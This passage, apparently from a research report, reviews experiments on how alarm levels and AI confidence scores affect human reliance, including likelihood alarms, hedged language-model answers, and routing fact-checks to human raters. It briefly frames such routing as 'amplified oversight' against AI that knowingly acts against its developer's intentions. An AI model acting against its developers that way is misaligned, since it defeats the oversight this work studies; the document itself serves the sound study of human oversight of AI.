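| Three levels | red | 16 | 14 | 0.88 | 16 |
| Three levels | yellow | 52 | 15 | 0.29 | 12 |
| Four levels | red | 16 | 14 | 0.88 | 16 |
| Four levels | amber | 18 | 9 | 0.50 | 12 |
| Four levels | yellow | 34 | 6 | 0.18 | 1 |

Overall, 30% of the containers were faulty. In the three-level system, a container with a yellow warning was about as likely to be faulty as one picked at random, so the warning was almost uninformative. In the four-level system, a container with a yellow warning was less likely to be faulty than average, even though the message beside the warning described the container's molecular weight as "potentially too high".

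With equal penalties, an ideal operator responds only when the predictive value is above one half. With two levels, this operator ignores all 68 alerts and makes 29 errors, because repairing every container with an alert would result in 39. With three levels, the operator repairs the 16 containers with red alarms and ignores the yellow warnings. Two of the repaired containers are sound and 15 of the yellow warnings are true, so the operator makes 17 errors. With four levels, the red alarms lead to 2 errors and the yellow ones to 6. The amber alerts lead to 9 whether the operator repairs all of those containers or none, so the total is still 17.

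The response counts allow a similar estimate for the students. With two levels, 57% of alerts were false and 43% were true, so 38 responses would include about 22 needless repairs, and 30 ignored alerts would include about 13 misses. The table gives the total for each system and the total that pure probability matching would have produced.

| Errors on the 68 alerts | Two levels | Three levels | Four levels |
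|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal operator | 29 | 17 | 17 |
| Students | 35 | 22 | 18 |
| Probability matching | 33 | 25 | 22 |

An ideal operator would have gained nothing from the fourth level, but the students made about four fewer errors with it. They responded to about the same number of the 52 alerts below red, 12 with three levels and 13 with four. With four levels, nearly all of these responses went to amber alerts, where a response was as likely to be right as wrong, whereas with three they were spread at random among alerts that were mostly false. The students also behaved more consistently with four levels, since they almost never responded to yellow alerts.

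Wiczorek and colleagues found significant differences in total errors between all three systems. The improvement came mainly from fewer needless repairs. Misses did not differ significantly, although the response counts imply they fell from about 13 with two levels to 9 with four. With about 15 students per system, the experiment could easily have failed to detect a difference of that size.

These error counts leave out the time that a response takes away from ordering chemicals. If a response costs $c$ points' worth of orders, it pays only when

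$$2p > 2(1-p) + c, \quad\text{which means}\quad p > 0.5 + \frac{c}{4}$$

A response that delays the ordering by a tenth of an order loses the operator 0.15 points and raises the threshold to about 54%, so the ideal operator would ignore the amber alerts too. In the experiment, students with more alarm levels completed no more orders than the others. In the earlier comparison of two and three levels, people with three levels did complete more orders, perhaps because people with the two-level alarm had responded to more of its alerts, so a third level could save more time.

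### Four levels or two?

The students with four levels responded to all the red alarms and most of the amber ones, and ignored almost everything else. Wiczorek and colleagues therefore suggested that people might have reduced the four levels to two, "act" and "ignore", with the boundary between yellow and amber. If so, a two-level alarm with the same boundary should work just as well.

*Do we really need more stages?* (Zirk, Wiczorek and Manzey, 2019) tested this with 60 students in the same simulation. It compared the three earlier systems with a two-level alarm that turned red only for what would have been amber or red alerts. About 69% of this system's alarms were true, and it stayed green for about seven faulty containers in every hundred, compared with one for the more sensitive alarms.

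The alarm with the higher threshold nevertheless produced the fewest misses, because people trusted it. Its users all made the same number of misses and the same number of needless repairs, which suggests that they simply followed the light. On the figures from the 2014 experiment, following the light produces 17 errors on the 68 cases, the same number as an ideal operator with four levels would make. Users of this alarm were also significantly better overall at telling faulty containers from sound ones than users of any other system. Users of the four-level alarm did significantly better on this measure than users of the sensitive two-level alarm, but not significantly better than users of the three-level alarm.

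Individual behaviour only partly fits the pattern of reducing the levels to two responses. Of the 14 people with four levels, 10 ignored nearly all the yellow warnings, and about half responded to nearly all the amber ones. The others responded to some alerts at a given level and ignored the rest, and there they did worse than the people with the simpler alarm.

The collapse was clearer in Balaud and Manzey's experiment, in which 48 people used three, four or five levels while doing two other tasks. With four levels, people responded to 97% of both the red alarms and the orange warnings, although only 55% of the orange warnings were true. They responded to 15% of the yellow warnings. A fifth level split the yellow warnings in two, and people responded to 36% of the more serious kind and 15% of the less serious kind. They could evidently tell these two levels apart, but this didn't help them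 because both levels called for the same response.

Balaud and Manzey conclude that four is the best number of levels, because people with four or five levels correctly repaired more faulty containers than people with three. Their full results support a fourth level less strongly than this comparison does.

| Share of all alerts | Three levels | Four levels | Five levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty container repaired | 17.6% | 26.3% | 26.4% |
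| Sound container repaired | 9.3% | 18.2% | 18.3% |

When the alarm went from three levels to four, correct repairs rose by 8.7 percentage points and needless repairs by 8.9. A miss and a needless repair each cost participants two cents, so the fourth level gained them nothing overall. It made them more willing to act, which would be an improvement only where misses are more serious than needless repairs. Balaud and Manzey make this argument and point out that misses are the more serious error in most places that use alarms.

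Shurtleff (1991), as summarised by Balaud and Manzey, tested up to eight levels. When the task was difficult, people did better with four or eight levels than with two, but Shurtleff found no such improvement with six. There is no obvious reason why six levels should be worse than both four and eight, so chance probably played a part.

A perfect decision-maker with two actions and no other information would also reduce several levels to two responses. The experiments suggest that people often find roughly the right cutoff themselves but follow it more reliably when the designer has set it for them.

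### When a miss costs more than a false alarm

The experiments penalized misses and needless repairs equally. If the penalty for a miss were nine times that for a needless repair, as at the bank, every alert level in the 2014 experiment would be above the 10% threshold for repair. With any of the three systems, an ideal operator would then repair all 68 containers, 39 of them needlessly.

If the students had responded as they did in the experiment, their costs at those prices would have been far higher: about 137 with two levels, 114 with three and 88 with four. Obeying the two-level alarm with the higher cut would have cost 65. People would presumably respond more often if they knew misses were so expensive, so these figures are not a forecast. But they show how much damage a habit of ignoring yellow warnings could do in a plant where most of those warnings are false and a missed fault is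 a disaster.

Another obstacle to the higher cut, according to Zirk and colleagues, is that few developers will want to sell a system that stays silent on purpose, because a company may be held responsible for an event that its alarm did not indicate. They recommend four levels as a compromise, because a four-level system still gives some warning of nearly every event.

Real events are also much rarer than 30%. If only 1% of containers were faulty, the same detector with the same cuts would be right in about 14% of red alarms, 2% of amber alerts and 0.5% of yellow ones. With equal penalties, an ideal operator would ignore all of them, and real operators might well lose patience even with red alarms. A designer would have to move the cuts or find a better detector before the number of levels mattered much.

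The participants were mostly students, who spent an hour or two with an unfamiliar simulation. A control-room operator with years of experience may know much better which alerts to ignore, or may have learned to ignore too many. Wiczorek, Manzey and their colleagues in Berlin also produced most of the direct comparisons between different numbers of levels, using versions of the same task.

### When operators can check for themselves

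A likelihood alarm did not help student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007). In two experiments with 12 pilots each, the pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying. They also watched a small traffic display for aircraft on course to come within three miles. An alert with either two or three levels drew their attention to likely conflicts. In the three-level version, the middle level was for aircraft that would pass at three or four miles.

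The third level made no overall difference to how quickly or accurately the pilots detected conflicts. In the first experiment, their steering error was about 7% larger with the third level. In the second, they detected conflicts less accurately with it when steering was hard.

One likely reason is that the two-level alert was already fairly trustworthy. In the first experiment, 78% of its alarms were true, compared with 81% of top-level alarms in the three-level version. In the second, the figures were 72% and 71%. The third level gave pilots a category of doubtful alerts without making the top alarm much more reliable, and the doubtful cases were also the ones they would find hardest to judge from the traffic display. In the Berlin experiments, by contrast, adding a third level raised the share of red alarms that were true from 43% to 88%.

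The pilots could also look at the traffic, while the Berlin students usually had only the light. When Manzey and colleagues let people check alarms against other data, people ignored far fewer of them, even when checking took more effort. A heavier workload weakened this effect. *Investigating benefits of likelihood alarm systems in presence of alarm validity information* (Wiczorek, Balaud and Manzey, 2015) found no advantage for likelihood alarms over two-level ones in experiments where checking was possible but took more effort.

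In theory, though, extra levels are more useful to people who have evidence of their own, such as a referee judging a tackle. *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation* (2018) states that an ideal person who combines a two-level alarm with their own observation usually performs worse than one who sees the detector's full reading.

For example, suppose an operator glimpses a sign that is three times as common on faulty containers as on sound ones and is independent of the detector. Seeing it triples the odds of a fault, with the following results.

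| Alert | Probability of a fault from the alert alone | After seeing the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels, red | 43% | 69% |
| Three levels, yellow | 29% | 55% |
| Four levels, amber | 50% | 75% |
| Four levels, yellow | 18% | 39% |

With three levels, the operator should repair every container that has both a yellow warning and the sign. With four, the operator can repair the amber ones and leave the yellow ones. The fourth level changes the decision here, although it was useless when the alert was the only evidence.

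Many people who oversee AI systems have evidence besides the alert, as a fraud analyst does who can see the customer's history. They have a reason to want more than two levels, but whether they benefit depends on whether they have time to look at the other evidence and combine it sensibly with the alert. The pilots had the evidence in front of them and still did no better with a third level.

The confidence displayed with an AI alert may also not fit the decision that the overseer has to make. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) compares three interfaces for security operations centres, where analysts sort through warnings of possible cyberattacks: a baseline, one whose confidence cues fit the decision, and one whose cues do not. Decisions were worse with the ill-fitting cues than with the baseline, which the paper attributes to greater overconfidence and misuse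 of thresholds. A vendor that sorts an AI system's scores into levels without knowing its customers' costs could cause the same problem.

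## Percentages, frequencies and hedged sentences beside AI advice

The students in the simulated chemical plant usually had only the alarm to rely on. An overseer who receives an AI's recommendation can often look at the same picture, email or customer record and form their own view. The confidence score then needs to help them decide when to trust the AI's answer over their own.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

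Suppose a bank's detector labels 100 payments as fraudulent or legitimate and gets 80 right. An analyst looks at each payment and accepts or rejects the label.

| | Analyst follows the label | Analyst rejects the label |
|---|---|---|
| Label is right (80 payments) | 68, correct | 12, under-reliance |
| Label is wrong (20 payments) | 14, over-reliance | 6, correct |

The analyst gets 74 payments right, six fewer than the detector would have got alone.

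It is easy to reduce one kind of error by increasing the other. If a stern warning made the analyst reject half the labels they now follow, over-reliance would fall from 14 payments to 7, but under-reliance would rise from 12 to 46, and only 47 payments would end up right. A confidence score helps only if most of the extra labels the analyst rejects are wrong.

Researchers count these errors in different ways. Counting every agreement with the AI as reliance overstates it, because people would often have given the same answer without help. Many experiments therefore have people answer first, then show them the AI's advice and let them change their answer. In *As Confidence Aligns*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) count a case as over-reliance only if the person was right at first, the AI was wrong and the final answer was wrong. Rates from experiments with different definitions can't be compared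 directly.

### High, medium and low confidence

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) gave 184 people 20 difficult logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. People answered alone, then saw an AI's answer marked as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The researchers scripted the AI to get half the puzzles right, well above the 26% that people got right alone in a pilot. They used labels instead of percentages partly because one earlier study had treated 75% as high confidence and another as medium.

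In this study, the AI's confidence counted as calibrated if it was high for a right answer or low for a wrong one. The advice raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points on the eight puzzles where confidence was calibrated, but by only 2 points on seven others where it was not.

This is an unusual meaning of "calibrated", because a "low" label can be accurate even if three in ten of the answers it marks are right. The experiment is better read as a test of whether people respond to "high" and "low", and they clearly did. When the AI was right and participants' first answers were wrong, they usually switched if its confidence was high and usually didn't if it was low. Yet the labels matched the outcome on only 8 of 15 puzzles, hardly better than chance. Nobody had told the participants how far to trust them.

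Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of the gap between 20 points and 2 points may come from the puzzles.

### Percentages that are ten points out

An earlier study from the same group as *As Confidence Aligns* used percentages. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people whether photos showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. People answered first, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence, shown as a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar. The AI was right 70% of the time in every group, and people without help were right about 65% of the time. The AI's confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group, and each score was within 15 points of that average.

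| Average confidence shown | Adoption of the AI's advice | Gain in accuracy | People who noticed the confidence was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 6.5 points | 29% |
| 70% | 57% | 11.9 points | (it was not off) |
| 80% | 70% | 7.2 points | 26% |

When the AI's confidence was ten points too high or too low, the benefit people got from it fell by around 40%. They followed wrong advice more often when the AI was overconfident and rejected right advice more often when it was underconfident.

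In a second experiment, 126 other people were warned if their AI was overconfident or underconfident, and got feedback on ten practice photos. About three quarters now recognised the problem, but this hardly helped them. People warned about an overconfident AI followed less wrong advice than those who weren't warned, but also rejected more right advice. Their accuracy rose by 8.0 points, not significantly more than the 7.2 without the warning. They trusted the AI's answers less, as well as its percentages, although the answers were just as accurate. This is a reason for operators to correct the scores before anyone sees them.

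Li and colleagues use "well-calibrated" to mean only that the AI's average confidence matched its average accuracy. An AI could meet that standard even if its individual confidence scores were unrelated to which answers were right.

### Confident accusations

People don't always believe an AI more when it is more confident. Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, asked 373 people to judge whether ten short accounts of events, such as a car accident or an operation, were true. Beside each account, people saw a supposed lie detector's verdict on a slider from −50 (a lie) to 50 (true), and they gave their own answer on the same scale. The AI was right 89% of the time for some people and 54% of the time for others.

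When the AI called an account a lie, people's answers were on average 19 points closer to "true" than the AI's. This gap was larger when the AI was more confident. When the AI called an account true, people's answers were only about 5 points closer to "lie" than the AI's.

The gap grows partly for arithmetic reasons. Someone who leaves the slider at 0 is 5 points from a score of −5 and 45 points from a score of −45. Even people who always move halfway towards the AI's score will show a larger gap when the score is more extreme, although they are following it just as closely.

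The more confident scores were no more likely to be right, because the researchers had assigned confidence at random. The better AI was right 89% of the time whether its score was 5 or 45. Someone who knew this and had no skill at spotting lies should have answered about 39 points from the middle every time with the better AI, and about 4 points with the weaker one. By this standard, people were right to discount the weaker AI's most confident verdicts.

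They did make poor use of the better AI. On a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, they scored 0.76 with its help, while it scored 0.90 alone. Loconte and colleagues suggest that people overrate their own ability to detect lies and are reluctant to accuse someone falsely. A fraud analyst who has to call a customer about a blocked payment might well feel the same reluctance, and showing the AI's confidence to more decimal places wouldn't remove it.

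### The AI's confidence rubs off

To weigh an AI's confidence against their own, overseers need to know how good their own judgment is. In *As Confidence Aligns*, 270 people predicted whether someone earned more than \$50,000 a year from eight facts, such as their age and occupation. They did 40 cases alone, 40 with an AI, and another 40 alone. The AI was right 80% of the time and its confidence averaged about 80%. The people were right about 64% of the time on their own, and this didn't change noticeably between the two solo rounds.

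Their confidence moved closer to the AI's in the second round and remained closer in the third, when the AI was no longer involved. The effect was weaker when people found out after each case whether they had been right. It did not detectably differ between people who took the AI's advice, worked with it as an equal or only watched it decide.

This made most people's confidence less accurate, because 201 of the 270 were overconfident but less confident than the AI in the second round, so moving towards the AI's confidence took them further from their true accuracy. In the first round, more accurate people were slightly more confident, but that relationship disappeared in the later rounds. Among people who received the AI's advice before making a final decision, those whose own confidence was worse calibrated rejected correct advice more often. They also followed incorrect advice less often,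 but their final decisions were less accurate overall.

No group did all three rounds without an AI, so practice could account for some of the change. Li and colleagues also displayed the AI's confidence only as a percentage. A label such as "high" might have less effect on how people rate their own confidence, because it gives them no particular number to move towards.

### Every point, or only high and low?

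These experiments give some clues about how finely people read a score, though they weren't designed to test this. In the puzzle experiment, when the AI was right, people became more willing to switch to its answer as its confidence label rose from low to medium to high. When the AI was wrong, a "medium" label misled them no more than a "low" one. Fregosi and colleagues also cite an earlier study in which people were more likely to trust an AI when its confidence was above 80% and more sceptical when it was below 60%.

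With the city photos, raising the average score from 60% to 80% raised adoption by 29 percentage points, or about 1.5 points for each point of confidence. If the effect is the same all along the scale, rounding to whole percentages, which moves a score by at most half a point, would change the chance that someone adopts a piece of advice by less than one percentage point. Rounding to the nearest ten could change it by up to seven points in either direction. But different groups of people saw the two averages. Someone who sees only scores around 80% may come to treat 80% as ordinary, and may respond quite differently when a single score rises from 70% to 80%.

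Loconte and colleagues sorted their scores into five ranges, each about ten points wide, and often found no significant difference between neighbouring ranges. When the better AI called an account a lie, the gap between its score and people's answers was larger in the top two ranges than in the lower ones, but the top two didn't differ significantly from each other. This is weak evidence that people read the scores simply as high or low, because the gap grows partly from the higher score itself, and the experiment may have been too small to detect finer differences.

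So people respond to large differences in confidence, and probably to differences of about ten points, but none of these results shows that they respond to a difference of one point.

### Frequencies in place of percentages

People often find frequencies, such as "72 out of 100", easier to understand than probabilities. *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* (Cao, Liu and Huang, 2024) tested this with 50 people and 15 pictures of moles, three of them cancerous. People judged each picture, saw the AI's answer, then gave a final answer. They were right 53% of the time at first and 67% after seeing the advice, while the AI alone was right 80% of the time.

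One group saw no confidence score, one saw the network's raw percentage, and one saw a corrected percentage. The fourth group saw the corrected score as a frequency: in 100 samples like this one, the AI would predict 72 to be benign, and 51 of those 72 would be benign. When people in the frequency group disagreed with the AI, they were more likely to switch to its answer if its confidence was higher. There was no detectable relationship in either percentage group.

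The wording may explain this better than the use of frequencies does. If a score of 72% is calibrated, then 72 out of 100 such moles are benign. The sentence applies the 72% twice, which gives about 51 out of 100, and this stretches the scale. Scores of 95% and 65% are 30 points apart, but in the sentence their final counts are about 90 and 42, which are 48 apart. People may have responded to the larger difference. (Or they may simply have read a long sentence more carefully than a number.)

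Over-reliance was no lower in any group that saw the AI's confidence. People who had disagreed with a wrong answer from the AI switched to it in 8 of 18 cases with no confidence shown, 12 of 24 with the raw percentage, 14 of 23 with the corrected percentage and 12 of 21 with the frequency. But with about 20 cases per group, the experiment could reliably detect only differences of around 40 percentage points or more. The positive result isn't very secure either, because it rests on 103 disagreements from roughly a dozen people.

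### Decimals and traffic lights

Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems*, come closer to testing fine-grained against coarse confidence. They had 104 people answer ten customer emails about Wi-Fi adapters by choosing among eight prepared replies that an AI had ranked. One group saw a score with two decimals beside the replies, and the other saw a green, yellow or red light.

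The AI's first choice was right for eight of the emails. For the other two, the right reply was in second place.

| Email | Scores of the first two replies | Lights | Right answers with scores | Right answers with lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sixth | 0.50 and 0.24 | yellow and red | 96% | 84% |
| Ninth | 0.57 and 0.43 | yellow and yellow | 66% | 88% |

The difference probably comes from where the colours change. For the sixth email, the right reply had a red light, which may have put people off, whereas a score of 0.24 beside one of 0.50 still looked like a possibility. For the ninth, people who saw two yellow lights had no reason to prefer the AI's first choice, so they had to work out the answer from the email. With scores, people had an incorrect ranking to follow.

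Hiding the order helped here only because the first choice was wrong and people could choose better by reading the replies. If the scores are calibrated, a reply scored 0.57 is the right one more often than a reply scored 0.43, so people who can't judge for themselves would choose the right reply less often if they didn't know which had the higher score.

Two emails are too few for a firm conclusion, and the displays differed in colour as well as in the number of levels. People who saw scores also did better on the fourth email, where the AI's first choice was right, and Markus and colleagues don't know why. The two groups found the work about equally demanding, so the simpler display didn't noticeably reduce effort.

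### Hedged sentences from language models

A language model can express doubt in the answer itself. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that were hard to look up. Most of them saw answers from an AI search engine, half of which were right. In one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase like "I'm not sure, but it seems". In another, half began with an impersonal phrase like "It's not clear, but it seems". Everyone could also search the internet.

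People who saw AI answers without a hedge got 64% of the questions right, compared with 73% for those who saw "I'm not sure" and 68% for those who saw "It's not clear". Only the improvement with "I'm not sure" was significant. People with no AI got 74%, which isn't surprising given that the AI was wrong half the time.

A hedge that is either present or absent works like a two-level confidence display. The researchers chose which answers to hedge at random, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. This isolates the effect of the wording.

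| Share of people's answers that were right | AI right, no hedge | AI right, hedge | AI wrong, no hedge | AI wrong, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, but..." | 92% | 89% | 44% | 52% |
| "It's not clear, but..." | 95% | 83% | 33% | 48% |

Both hedges made people more likely to reject wrong answers and somewhat more likely to reject right ones. Rejecting answers at random would do as much harm as good with an AI that is right half the time, so people must have been doing more than that. Some reported that a hedge led them to open the links or run their own search. A hedge may therefore help even when it carries no information, if people have the time and means to check.

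However, when the AI was wrong and hedged, about half of people's final answers still matched its answer, so a model that hedged only its wrong answers would still have misled people often. The group that saw "I'm not sure" was also less willing to use the system again.

Another drawback of using hedges as confidence scores is that readers disagree about what they mean. In *Are numerical or verbal explanations of AI the key to appropriate user reliance*, Papenkordt, Ngonga Ngomo and Thommes (2025) compared numerical and verbal explanations in an experiment with 441 people. Numerical explanations, such as a measure of certainty, helped people notice uncertain cases and errors, but people relied on the advice much less than the stated certainty justified. Verbal explanations increased reliance and the risk of over-reliance. People who got both relied on the AI even more and trusted it more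 blindly.

The verbal explanations in that experiment, like those a language model might give for its answer, contained reasons as well as a degree of confidence. A fluent reason can persuade people whether or not the answer is right. The result is a warning against using explanations to make up for a missing score, but an operator can't use it to decide whether to replace "87%" with "probably".

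### Confidence in a word, a step or a whole answer

Some researchers use "granularity" to mean how much of an answer each confidence score covers, rather than how fine the scale is. A long answer from a language model may contain several claims, and the model's confidence may differ between them. An operator has to decide what each score applies to as well as how many values it can take.

| | Two levels | Whole percentages |
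|---|---|---|
| One score for the whole answer | "high" | "87%" |
| One score for each claim | "high" for the card's location, "low" for the device | "96%" for the card's location, "61%" for the device |

Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, varied what the score applied to. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an answer from a language model, and half the answers were wrong. One group saw no scores, and another saw a single percentage for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the main claim and the arguments for and against it, each with its own percentage. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red, and could get the exact figure for a word by pointing at it.

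Shading the words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. The diagram didn't change agreement, but people who saw it checked less. They clicked a link for 32% of the questions, compared with 56% in the group without scores, and ran a web search for 25%, compared with 34%. Accuracy was between 62% and 66% in all four groups, with no significant differences.

More detail therefore didn't make people more careful, and word-level scores are easy to misread. A word's probability measures how likely the model was to write it at that point. It can be low because the model could have phrased the sentence in several ways, and it can be high even when the claim is false. Seeing little red in a false answer may have reassured people.

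The groups' scores differed in method or layout, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this design by arguing that scores for words, steps and whole answers need different methods and displays in practice. An operator worried about copying would also reveal much more with a score for every word than with one score per answer.

An overseer may gain more from knowing which claim is doubtful than from a more precise overall score. If only the claim about the device were marked "low" confidence, the analyst would know what to check without needing a number.

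### Turning scores into advice

Apple's *Human Interface Guidelines* for app designers recommend translating confidence values into concepts people already understand and, where possible, into suggestions for action. The bank's screen could show "let through", "call the customer" or "block" instead of a percentage.

In theory, a perfect analyst loses nothing from this if the screen is their only evidence and the cuts are in the right places, which for the bank's earlier costs were about 3% and 70%. The analyst also doesn't need to know the threshold. But the designer has to know the costs, and "block" looks the same at 71% as at 99%. If the analyst knows that the customer is on holiday abroad, that evidence could easily outweigh 71% but might not outweigh 99%. Advice in this form suits overseers who have little evidence of their own, but they are also the least likely to catch the AI's mistakes.

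### An experiment on the number of levels

Few of these experiments varied the number of levels, and those that did changed something else as well. Markus and colleagues replaced numbers with colours. Fregosi and colleagues used only labels, and the city-photo experiments used only percentages. In several experiments the scores also carried little or no information about which answers were right, so paying attention to small differences between them couldn't have helped anyone.

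A proper test needs scores that are calibrated across the whole scale. Checking calibration at every whole percentage from 0 to 100, with a standard error of one point, would take about 167,000 past cases. Generating artificial cases with known probabilities, as in the wildfire experiments, would be simpler.

Everyone would judge the same cases with the same advice, but different groups would see the confidence score with two decimals or rounded to 101, eleven, three or two possible values. The screen would always show a percentage, which would be the average for the bin. A score of 0.8734 could therefore appear as "87.34%", "87%", "90%", "83%" or "75%". Each of these would be calibrated, and the groups would differ only in how finely the score was rounded.

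Participants would need some evidence of their own and would answer once before seeing the AI's advice, so that researchers could count cases of over-reliance and under-reliance. They would also need to know how serious each kind of mistake is. Some participants should have a decision threshold at the edge of a confidence bin and others in the middle of one, where rounding does the most harm.

For each display, the researchers could calculate how well a perfect reader would do with the same evidence. If perfect readers do better with 101 values than with eleven but real people don't, people are failing to use the information in the extra digits. If people do worse with 101 values, the extra digits are hurting their performance.

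The differences are likely to be small, so the experiment would have to be large. To have the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 75% to 77%, it would require about 7,100 independent decisions per display, or around 180 people making 40 decisions each. In practice it would need more people, because one person's decisions tend to be alike. Paid professionals, like the raters in some fact-checking experiments, would be a better test than online volunteers, who rarely face consequences for their mistakes.

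The same data could show whether people pay attention to individual percentage points. If they do, they should follow the advice more often at 89% than at 81%. If they mostly look at the first digit, they should follow it about equally often at those two scores, but noticeably more often at 80% than at 79%. Rounding to the nearest ten would then remove very little information that they use, and would eliminate the jump between 79% and 80%.

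## Fact-checking with AI: confidence used for routing and confidence shown to raters

An operator can use a confidence score to decide which cases people review, and can also show the score to those people. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) used one score for both. The work comes from Google DeepMind, which wants people to be able to supervise AI systems that outperform them, with help from other AI systems. The company calls this amplified oversight. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) places it in the first line of defence against AI that knowingly acts against its developer's intentions.

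The researchers tested fact-checking on 1,918 sentences from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Three trained raters checked each sentence, and their majority verdict ("accurate" or "inaccurate") counted as the right answer. An AI fact-checker and several hundred people recruited online then tried to match that verdict.

### A score made by counting

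The fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model that newer ones have since overtaken. The researchers trained it to break a sentence into claims, search the web, pick out quotations, reason about each claim and give a verdict. They ran it 50 times on every sentence and discarded answers in the wrong format, which left about 33 per sentence. The majority verdict became the AI's answer, and the share of answers that agreed with it became the confidence score. Because there were only two possible verdicts, the score couldn't fall below 0.5. The scores were fairly well calibrated.

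A score like this is less precise than it looks. With 33 answers, it can take only 17 values, about three percentage points apart. It also varies by chance. If 62% of the model's answers to a sentence agree in the long run, the standard error for 33 answers is more than eight points, so a second batch could easily give 55% or 70%.

### Sending the doubtful sentences to people

The AI alone got 87.7% of the sentences right. In the first wave of the study, 475 people rated the sentences without AI help and were individually right 75.1% of the time. Taking the majority verdict on each sentence raised this to 80.6%, still well below the AI's accuracy.

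Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's verdict when the AI's confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority's verdict for the other 280 sentences. Sorting mammograms by an AI score works the same way. The second row of the table follows from the other two rows.

| Sentences | Number | AI right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
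| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

The combined accuracy was

$$87.7 + \frac{280}{1{,}918} \times (71.3 - 60.5) \approx 89.3\%$$

That is about 30 more sentences judged correctly than with the AI alone. Routing helped only because accuracy on the doubtful sentences dropped less for people (11 points) than for the AI (32 points).

The researchers picked the 0.62 cutoff after seeing the results for the same sentences, which tends to exaggerate the benefit. The same cutoff gave 90.3% in a later wave with fresh human ratings, so the gain wasn't just luck in the first set of ratings. The researchers did not test the cutoff on new sentences.

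### Would a two-level flag have been enough?

The routing rule depends only on whether a score is above 0.62. A two-level flag split at 0.62 would have sent the same 280 sentences to people and produced the same 89.3%.

To find that cut, however, somebody has to compare people with the AI at many possible cuts. Routing at a range of cuts below 0.74 was more accurate than the AI alone. If a vendor had supplied a ready-made flag with its cut at 0.75, it would have sent people 611 sentences, more than twice as many, and the combined accuracy would have been no better than the AI's. An operator who saw only the flag could have noticed that routing wasn't helping, but couldn't have tried a lower cut.

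The search didn't require many digits, though. Scores rounded to the nearest ten per cent allow cuts at 0.55, 0.65 and 0.75, and 0.65 would probably have worked nearly as well as 0.62. Three equal levels between 0 and 1 have a boundary at 0.67, which might also have worked, by luck. Two levels split at 0.5 would have been useless because almost every sentence would have counted as "high".

The right threshold also depends on the costs of mistakes and reviews. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) describes a content moderation system that takes these costs into account. A second model estimates the probability that a language model's decision about a post is right, and the system sends the post to a human reviewer if that estimate is below the threshold. In the paper, a review costs about 0.64 times as much as an undetected mistake. If reviewers are always right,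 a review is then worthwhile when the chance of a mistake is above 64%, so the threshold should be 0.36.

Their cost formula implies a cutoff of 0.68 instead. It penalizes each missed mistake and also rewards each one caught, which doubles the apparent value of catching a mistake. In their tests, the best cutoff under this formula was near 0.5. An operator who has the scores can correct the double counting by changing one number, but one who receives only "trust" or "escalate" has to accept the vendor's calculation.

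Bachar and colleagues also have the language model indicate why it can't decide. If the evidence is incomplete, the post goes to a senior reviewer, and if the moderation policy doesn't cover the case, somebody revises the policy. Even a very precise confidence score can't distinguish between these two reasons.

Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, prove that ideal routing of this kind requires sorting cases finely enough that no group mixes cases where the person is more likely to be right with cases where the AI is. Two groups can be enough, as with the bank's two-level display, but the boundary between them may be complicated. The more specialised a person's knowledge is, the more kinds of case the router has to tell apart. If the person knows things that the system can't observe, as a doctor may about a long-standing patient, the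 router generally can't find the ideal boundary.

The AI's confidence gives only one of those two chances. That was enough for the DeepMind sentences because the human raters' accuracy varied much less than the AI's.

### When the score doesn't find the mistakes

In a follow-up also led by Jain, with a newer model and harder tasks, routing improved accuracy very little. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, gave GPT-5-mini and more than 420 people questions that tested expert knowledge, web research, reading of long documents and detection of deception. They avoided one weakness of the earlier study by choosing the cutoffs on 40% of the questions and testing them on the remaining 952. The AI alone got 68.9% right, the human majority 49.9%, and the best routing rule 69.3%, a gain of about four questions over the AI alone. The researchers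 estimated that they had about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

People were right where the AI was wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect router could have gained no more than 8.9 points. The confidence score couldn't be used to find those questions because it was similar for right and wrong answers, and on the deception tests it distinguished them no better than chance. The AI outperformed unaided people even where it was least confident, getting 37.7% of 122 such questions right compared with their 28.4%.

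Xu and colleagues used the model's own stated confidence, averaged over up to 20 answers and then corrected against past results. *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels* (Lail, 2026) shows how inaccurate such statements can be. Lail gave a current language model written descriptions of 500 weighted three-sided dice and asked it to predict how 100 rolls of each would turn out. The error in the table is the sum of the gaps between predicted and true probabilities, and can range from 0 to 2.

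| What the description revealed | Average error | Average stated confidence, 0 to 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 90.9 |
| A weak hint | 0.54 | 0.4 |
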